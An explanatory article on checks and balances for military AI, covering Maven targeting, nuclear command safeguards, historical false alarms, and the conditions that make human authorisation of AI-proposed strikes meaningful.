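# Checks and balances for military AI: human authorisation, redundancy and shared goals

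## What counts as a check on a military AI system?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets or guiding a weapon. Some of it handles supplies and maintenance, but the most serious questions arise in targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and with what. A check on such a system is any person, device, rule or institution that can stop or change an action, or expose a wrongful one, and that the system cannot override.

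The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military, is a prominent example of AI in targeting. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice the number in January, and a senior official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported these figures from officials who were praising the system at a conference. The figures do not include how many of the targets the software proposed or how many of the strikes were mistakes.

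### From sensor to strike

"Kill chain" is officers' term for the sequence from first sighting to attack. The US Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the wording grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the service's chief of staff, who predicted that it would soon be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface.

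People could move through the chain quickly long before Maven. On 7 April 2003, at about 2 p.m., someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target (Benitez, 2017, *It's About Time*). The strike did not kill Hussein, and American soldiers captured him that December.

To see where software is now used, suppose that a drone's camera passes over a truck that may be a missile launcher. The first task is detection. Commanders have already told intelligence staff what to look for and where. In the past, an analyst had to notice the truck on a screen. Maven now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Its image-recognition algorithms detect and classify objects automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon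 formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The next task is identification, in which staff confirm that the truck is a launcher, fix its position and keep a sensor on it. If they lose it, they may have to start again. On Maven's display, a yellow box marks a possible target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

Staff then work out a recommendation that covers the effect they want, the harm nearby civilians might suffer, and the aircraft and munitions within reach. One component of Maven proposes a weapon for each target. Authorisation is a separate act, although the U.S. Air Force's published manual, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, puts recommendation and authorisation into a single step called "target". Staff must check the plan against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders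 on when, where and against whom force may be used. They must then obtain approval. During the action, someone confirms again that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it.

Review is the last step in the chain. Sensors observe the site again, and staff compare the result with the effect the commander wanted. This comparison measures success, but finding out whether the truck was a launcher at all would require different questions and probably different people.

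Software has thus moved furthest into the stages before anyone fires. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places its use mainly in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw Maven, said the system could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would leave a single approving officer 3.6 seconds for each. Actual campaigns have run well below that rate. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks of strikes on Iran.

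Speed is only part of the difficulty. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that a person can keep the formal authority to decide while drifting into the role of a supervisor. By then, the software has filtered the data, ranked the options and framed the choice. The essay offers reasoning but no measurements. In the case of the truck, an officer who receives three ranked targets can reject them all but has no way of knowing about a fourth that the software left out.

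### Software that advises and weapons that select

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that ranks, recommends or drafts decisions that a person then takes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the work of such systems into describing (flagging a vehicle), predicting (forecasting troop movements) and recommending (nominating a target).

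An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or sound, and it applies force when the readings match a stored target profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when. In September 2026 government experts meeting in Geneva settled on a similar description, which InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports as one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

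Neither definition depends on AI. Even a simple landmine qualifies, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears, and the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. A drone that a pilot flies and fires remotely need not qualify, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. A weapon that only navigates by itself does not qualify either. According to the ICRC, forces now typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening.

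The two types differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun observe, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. A check on the weapon therefore has to be a limit set beforehand or a means of stopping it, while a check on advice depends on whether the user can challenge it.

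The same weapon can move from one category to the other with a change of setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it independently. A crew's orders are therefore a better guide to human control than the system's label.

International debate has focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software that advises on targeting has had much less attention. Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the campaign group Article 36, argue in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that states should stop using AI to recommend targets until rules exist. Whether or not states should halt this use, there is a strong case for examining both kinds of system together, because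 if a person approves whatever the software proposes, the result differs very little from what an autonomous weapon would have done.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", or cycle of decisions. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each action. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch published influential definitions of these terms for weapons in 2012.

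In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks that the Pentagon should give up the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". One of his objections is that which term applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop covers driving the car, but on it if the loop covers only the distance to the car in front. The same ambiguity affects a pilot who gives a general order to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, which then works out the details.

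His more damaging objection is that the terms indicate only that a person is present, not what that person knows or has time to do. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target before the gun fires. The operator has so little time that some critics class them as out of the loop. This arrangement may still be a sensible way to stop a mortar round, but the operator's certification would be poor evidence that someone had exercised judgement.

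The loop also draws attention to whoever is nearest the machine. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew in its first report. Federal investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the operators' errors more likely. DiNapoli would replace the loop with meaningful human control, the standard that people must understand, direct and answer for a system's use of force, though its details are disputed. The older terms are still useful for describing what power a person formally holds, but establishing whether the person can use that power requires evidence.

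### Dividing the power to act

The phrase "checks and balances" comes from constitutional theory. A legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out and courts judge the result, and each can obstruct the others. Accountants apply the same idea when they bar the clerk who orders goods from approving the payment, and send in an auditor afterwards. In a military strike, the powers to divide are proposing a target, approving it, carrying out the attack and investigating it. If different people or programs hold these powers, none of them can complete a harmful act alone.

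Armed forces already divide the work of targeting to some extent. Under the U.S. Air Force manual, intelligence staff analyse the enemy, operators plan and carry out the attack, and military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The manual justifies this division by the many kinds of expertise that targeting needs, so restraint is a by-product. When time is short and a target appears outside the day's plan, the manual instead recommends running steps in parallel and giving the work to one team, because separate teams may become isolated and share less information. It also accepts that an armed drone that finds a target may attack it without a lengthy approval process.

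Those are reasonable ways to deal with a fleeting target, but they remove some of the separation that a check depends on. Software can remove more without any change to the organisation chart. If one program finds the target, ranks it, estimates civilian harm and then processes the images of the damage, four officers may hold separate powers but all rely on the same source. Annett and Giordano describe the end state as a feedback loop, in which commanders infer the outcome from the same data systems that informed the decision. An approver needs the authority to refuse, enough time, and some information that did not come from the proposer.

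Dividing a decision among designers, commanders and operators takes time and can blur responsibility. Adding checks does not make a force safer if they leave nobody able to act or nobody answerable.

Checks can act at different points. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Human authorisation requires a named person to approve an action, or a bounded set of actions, between deciding and intervening. Redundancy means using more than one component, person or organisation for a task, such as a second sensor or a second analyst, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Shared goals or limits apply to the aims themselves. For instance, two hostile governments might both refuse to let software launch an attack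 on a city, even if they agree on nothing else.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a battery commander may have full control of a missile launcher while the government is losing control of the war.

### False alarms and misses

Each of these checks has to cope with false alarms, where a harmless object is treated as a target, and misses, where a real threat is not recognised.

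A coastal-defence system examines 200 contacts a day, a contact being any vessel or aircraft that its sensors pick up. Ten are hostile. The software flags 90% of the hostile contacts and 5% of the others, which on an average day gives these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 18.5 | 181.5 | 200 |

The software sorts about 95% of all contacts correctly, and yet 9.5 of its 18.5 flags, about half, are wrong. The reason is that harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the few attackers. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of all contacts, *d* the share of hostile contacts that the software flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

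share of flags that are correct = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Here the share of flags that are correct is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%. Had 100 of the 200 contacts been hostile, the same software would have produced 90 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 95% of its flags would have been right. A trial with many enemy craft can therefore overstate how well the system would perform on a quiet coast.

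The operators can adjust how suspicious a contact must look before the software flags it. If a stricter setting flags 60% of hostile contacts and 1% of the rest, false alarms fall to 1.9 a day and misses rise from one to four. A looser setting that flags 99% and 20% would miss only one hostile contact in ten days but raise 38 false alarms a day. Better sensors or more time to look could reduce both errors together. With the same evidence, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. The right setting depends on how much harm each error would do, since a false alarm could lead to a fishing boat being sunk with its crew and a miss could let an attacker into the harbour.

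Adding a check also changes the trade-off between sparing harmless vessels and stopping hostile ones. An officer who can veto a flag will save some fishing boats but occasionally let an attacker through. Requiring two sensors to agree before anyone fires has a similar effect, while requiring only one has the opposite effect. A ban on firing beyond a certain distance from shore protects every vessel farther out, harmless or hostile. If the officer reviews only the 18.5 flagged contacts, even perfect judgement cannot find the hostile one among the other 181.5.

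## What do the checks on nuclear weapons teach?

Nuclear command is the oldest worked-out system of checks on catastrophic force. It faces a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux, who studies how command systems behave in crises, describes it as a demand that weapons always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. A government that relies on deterrence wants its weapons to be reliable because an enemy who expected them to fail might attack. The scholar Scott Sagan, in a passage that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, thinks that political leaders have asked the military to do the impossible.

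The two demands conflict because most safeguards against a wrongful launch can also obstruct a rightful one. A lock may jam, and a second officer may be ill or dead when the order comes.

### Keys and crews

In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a Cold War night with a crewmate in an underground launch centre in Montana. Around midnight, they received a message from the Pentagon ordering them to prepare to fire dozens of Minuteman missiles, which are American intercontinental missiles kept in silos.

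*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if the order to launch came today. The Pentagon's command centre broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Under the two-person rule, the two officers of each crew must act together. They open a safe with two locks, only one of which each officer can open, and take out a sealed card. If the code on the card matches the code in the message, they enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.

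Five such crews control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew's pair of keys counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch could still go ahead if six of the ten officers refused. This is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four refusals from four different crews would stop the launch, because a crew needs both its keys to vote.

The rule therefore requires both officers in a crew to agree, but only two of the five crews to vote for a launch, so no single officer can either launch the missiles or prevent a launch. Suppose that each officer, independently of the others, had a one-in-ten chance of failing to turn the key. Any given crew would vote only 81% of the time, but at least two of the five would do so 99.4% of the time. The rule resolves the dilemma well, provided that the order should be carried out.

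### Locks on the warheads

Around 1960, American inspectors visited allied airfields in Europe and found aircraft on alert with nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked one sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

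In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The first were three-digit combination locks. Later versions take codes of up to twelve digits, and too many wrong attempts disable the weapon. Designers also buried the device deep inside the warhead, so that anyone who tried to bypass it would ruin the bomb. A crew that has the weapon therefore can't use it without a code from their superiors.

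The armed forces at first resisted the locks. They accepted them partly because the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. Some resistance may have lasted longer. Blair reported that for years the unlock code at Minuteman silos was eight zeros, which would have made the lock useless against insiders. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that this story confuses permissive action links with other devices that control use. Submarines went without an equivalent for decades because it is hard to get messages to them and thieves can hardly reach them. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices to their missiles only in 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact with Washington was physically able to fire.

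### Two kinds of sensor

Locks and keys cannot stop a genuine order that rests on a false warning. To guard against false warnings, the United States uses two kinds of sensor that work by different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Something that resembles a rocket's heat is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis which concluded that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they share a way of failing.

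But the second confirmation takes time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and according to Knight-Boyle, radar would detect it roughly ten minutes after launch. She cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Officers use dual confirmation to assess an attack, but it does not prevent a president from ordering a launch on satellite evidence alone.

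In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often the system raised an alarm. They described three levels of conference. At the first, duty officers at four command posts discussed the data. More senior people joined at the second level if the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, thought a threat possible. The president would join only at the third. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days. Four went to the second level and none to the third. No attack came in those 18 months, so any alarm would have been false, however good the sensors were.

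### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, simulated data got into NORAD's live computer system, and screens showed a mass raid by Soviet missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had warned the Air Force about serious problems with the computers, but the Air Force accepted them that September anyway. The Pentagon's investigator never managed to reproduce the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

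The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews nevertheless ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

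Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a single chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. Three days later, its engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

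The officers recognised the error within minutes because two of the sensor systems fed the command posts directly as well as through NORAD, and the direct lines showed nothing. The numbers also didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between posts. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing traffic. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, in most circumstances, he should compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the crews. GAO judged in 1981 that such changes should prevent a repeat, but by 1985 it was reporting that false events had continued.

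Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call about an attack and did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and the Union of Concerned Scientists to June 1980. His military assistant, William Odom, had a similar call about one missile off Oregon. In the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom wonders how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

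The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because the sensor was wrong. Infrared detectors on Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the system reported one American missile and then four more. Soviet radars would need several minutes to confirm or rule out an attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm before he had any proof. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the warning system because it was new. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack.

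Luck played a part in all these cases. The faulty chip in 1980 produced nonsense, but the 1979 data came from a simulation and looked like a raid, so only the sensors could expose it. If the clouds had registered as two hundred missiles instead of five, Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt. Hart and Goldwater nonetheless concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the machines' errors. They were less sure that the same people could have recognised a real attack if it had followed stray data.

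Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* uses Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" for the difficulty of interpreting close calls, which can count as evidence for or against the checks. There have been too few to settle the question. If the checks failed in one serious alarm out of ten, a run of four alarms would still end safely about two times in three.

### The gap at the top

Every check on the launch crews concerns whether an order is genuine. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to consent. The president proves their identity to the command centre with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit", and the centre could send out the order a minute later.

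In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and discharged him in 1975 for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. A general later claimed that Hering had attached conditions to turning his key. Hering denied this and said he had always been willing to follow orders, but had assumed that some check on the president existed.

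The Air Force had a reasonable case against launch officers questioning their orders. An officer underground knows almost nothing about why an order has come, and missiles would deter nobody if every crew had to investigate before launching. But Hering had asked about the people above him, and no lock or code at that level tested the president's judgement either.

Knight-Boyle finds that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to question an order, and they have a duty to refuse an illegal one. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told her that he could not imagine them simply obeying, though he granted that it was possible in theory. They would have time to ask questions if a president called without warning, but might have only minutes during an apparent attack. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger,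 asked officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order from Nixon. In January 2021 General Mark Milley asked to be called if one came from Donald Trump, though neither he nor Schlesinger had the legal power to stop such an order.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that officials could lose time arguing over whether the exception applied, and that the plan would in practice give unelected officials a veto. Blair would go further by ruling out both first use and launch on warning, and by redesigning the chain of command. The objection about time is weakest when the president acts unprompted, which is the case that worried Hering.

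### Authority that passes on a condition

A president may also die before giving an order. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him. From 1957 to 1968, American standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to change these orders, and he did. Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance permissions as warning systems and communications improved. Arceneaux argues that delegating authority over nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes their use more likely, because more people can then start it.

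The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same contingency and, by most accounts, put it on duty in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the high command would first have to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and links to the General Staff had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

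It is unclear how free the crew would have been to refuse. After the Cold War, Soviet officials and engineers gave conflicting accounts of whether a version without a crew ever went into service. Russian officers have since said that Perimeter still works, but no outsider has verified this or knows what has changed. Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait. That is a serious argument, but the system replaces the risk of a hurried leader with the risk that sensors and broken cables mislead the crew or machine left in charge.

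### Promises to keep people in nuclear decisions

The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. American diplomats repeated the commitment in October 2025. In February 2026 a senior defence official told The Washington Post that a human remained in the loop on all decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons. The joint commitment is broader than the official's assurance, because "informing" a decision includes the warning that leads to it. Congress used similar language in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, but under the heading "sense of Congress", which normally introduces an opinion rather than a binding duty.

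In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their understanding did not define control or provide for inspection. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. The resolution does not bind states, and several nuclear powers voted against it.

A US Senate committee approved a stricter rule in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made that month, to ban AI in nuclear targeting. This matters because presidents choose, in an emergency, mainly from options that planners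 have prepared. Software that selected the targets could shape all of the president's options without making the launch decision.

AI could also become part of the warning system. Supporters hope that faster analysis of sensor data would give leaders more time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that people would need to check the result, which could use up the minutes saved. A system that is highly accurate on average may still report missiles that do not exist, and a neural network often gives no reasons that an officer could examine quickly. The paper gives no measurements of how long the checking would take. Even so, an AI that reads data from the existing satellites would only analyse the same evidence faster, so it could not replace the radars.

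### From a few decisions to thousands

Conventional targeting involves far more decisions than nuclear command, and people of low rank make many of them. A two-person rule would be feasible at the estimated pace of the strikes on Iran. If two officers each spent ten minutes on each of 400 targets a day, the work would take 133 hours, or about 17 officers on eight-hour shifts. At the hourly rate that Vice Admiral Whitworth claimed for Maven, the same rule would need 333 officers working at all times.

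The shortage of time is therefore partly a matter of choice. Amoroso and his co-authors contrast a missile in flight, which leaves less than half an hour to respond whatever anyone does, with pressure from commanders to keep pace with a machine. Their example is Gaza, where unnamed Israeli sources told journalists that AI had raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds, however, has no time to spare, and waiting for a second officer's approval would make it miss.

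A second officer is also less useful in targeting than in a launch centre. Two Minuteman officers only have to check whether codes match, but two officers looking at the same blurred truck on the same screen can easily make the same mistake. The two-person rule therefore protects better against a rogue officer than against a shared error.

Coded locks carry over in part to autonomous weapons. A commander could lock a drone so that it attacks only in a certain area or before a certain hour. But forces often want autonomy because jamming will cut the link that would carry a code, and they then have the same problem as with submarines, in thousands of cheap weapons. The usual alternative is to give permission in advance. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares advance permission for nuclear weapons with cyber defence, where defenders may need authority to act before anyone can consult a president.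 The United States could withdraw its advance nuclear permissions because communications improved, but they may not improve on a front line under heavy jamming.

Separate sensors look like the most useful of these checks for conventional AI, and the easiest to lose by accident. The bomber command recognised the error caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 because it received data directly from some sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. Maven merges its sources into one display, which saves time, but an officer who sees only that display cannot make the same comparison. Keeping some of the original feeds available to the approver would cost little compared with the system itself.

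Nuclear warning has another advantage that no procedure can supply. Half an hour after a false report of incoming missiles, everyone knows it was false, and engineers can start looking for the fault. But when a strike destroys a truck that software wrongly identified as a launcher, the strike may count as a success unless someone investigates on the ground. The officers will then trust the software a little more next time.

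## What makes human authorisation a real check?

When software proposes a strike, the officer asked to authorise it has to judge whether the proposal is right, unlike a missile crew comparing two codes. Authority, time and independent information help, but the officer must also be able and willing to use them.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

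Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or the consequences. Overseers lack it if the stop button is broken, or if they have a right to object but everyone at headquarters ignores objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, including the system's state, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do. Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or distracted person may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An officer whose promotion depends on the number of strikes might meet the other three conditions and still approve everything.

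Human authorisation can fail as a check when just one condition is missing. In Iraq in 2003, after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate step. According to a 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, and the change automatically started an engagement that hit a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know the order would do this or had forgotten under pressure. The new step had given the crew more control over launches without ensuring that they understood what their orders would do.

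According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. So if an officer could not fairly be blamed for a mistaken strike because nobody had given them the facts or enough time, their approval was not an effective check either.

Motivation may be the hardest condition to meet. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into how the AI had decided, and work that contributed something. Marking exams is very different from targeting, but an officer who spends a whole watch confirming a machine's work could lose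 interest for similar reasons.

The four conditions are a good checklist for any approval procedure. However, they do not specify how much knowledge is enough, so two armies with very different procedures could both claim to meet them.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way engineers could use. They adapted John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Under this theory, people lack control when they act from a phobia, which doesn't respond to reasons, or because they were brainwashed, since the process is then someone else's.

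Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so even if the facts were different. For example, it would have to detect whether children were near the target, and the attack would have to change if they were. One correct result therefore proves little. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

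Maven had a related problem. Its image recognition had been trained on footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was of little use in Ukraine until the developers added images from there.

The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. An organisation cannot satisfy the condition just by naming someone as responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Calling the safety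 driver responsible would not be enough unless the driver had suitable training and a practical means of acting on that responsibility.

This account covers the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, while Sterz and colleagues focus on the individual overseer. On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even when it does not follow the operator's wishes, as long as it follows the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a legislator or a designer. A system under meaningful human control can also serve a bad cause.

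Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always favour a single action. Suppose one way of attacking a launcher endangers three civilians and another exposes a friendly patrol to fire. Thoughtful commanders might choose differently, and neither need be mistaken. It is then unclear which option a system would have to choose to count as tracking human reasons. Software that presents a single recommendation would also hide the choice from the officer.

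### Four ways to give authority

An armed force can require a person's authority at several points, and each arrangement catches different errors.

| Form of authorisation | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | A misidentified target, or a bus that has just pulled up beside it | Harm that builds up over several strikes |
| Approval of a bounded mission (area, time, target class, number of strikes) | Any strike outside the limits | Any error inside the limits |
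| Veto during a delay | Errors that someone notices before the delay ends | Everything that nobody has looked at |
| Abort command | A late change at the target | Errors that come to light after the link fails or the weapon is too close |

Approving each target separately uses the freshest information but takes the most time. It also leads officers to judge each strike by itself. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that an autonomous system may take hundreds of small steps a minute that each look permissible but are harmful as a sequence. Suppose that over two days software proposes strikes on six bridges, each of which carries enemy supplies. An officer could reasonably approve any one strike because civilians can use the other bridges, but the sixth strike cuts a town off from its only hospital. If a different officer handled each proposal, the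 town would be isolated without anyone having decided to isolate it.

A limit on the whole mission could prevent this. Permission to destroy at most three bridges would stop the sequence halfway, provided that whoever set the limit had thought about the town. But a limited permission still allows mistakes within its limits. If the permission is for military trucks in a certain valley until noon, a farmer's truck that resembles a military one is at risk all morning.

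When the officer is busy, asleep or cut off by jamming, a system that needs approval for each target does not attack, but one that the officer can only veto goes ahead. Oktenli therefore wants the system to hold before any high-stakes action and to abort unless approval arrives within a set time. He would match the requirement to the stakes, so a drone could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, while a loitering munition near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval.

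Oktenli's hold is a sensible default for attacks that can wait. He says he does not want to slow autonomous systems to human speed, but the hold would do that for the actions it covers. It would also give an enemy a reason to jam the link, since jamming would stop the attack. An abort command has the opposite weakness, because jamming prevents the operator from recalling the weapon.

### Rules for the software around the decision

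In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over the rules, software versions, records and final approvals in an AI-supported decision, even when a private company supplies the model. Their proposed design treats the model as a replaceable part that produces analysis. State-owned software then checks the analysis against policy and passes it to reviewers.

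They set out four rules for the design:

- Authorised staff can contest an output, which means rejecting or overriding it without bringing the rest of the work to a halt. If rejecting one target meant redoing the whole day's plan, officers would seldom do it.
- Staff can trace an output to the model and version that produced it, the data behind it and the rules that shaped it.
- Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review.
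- An output cannot execute itself. The model produces advice, and only an authorised person can turn it into an order to use force.

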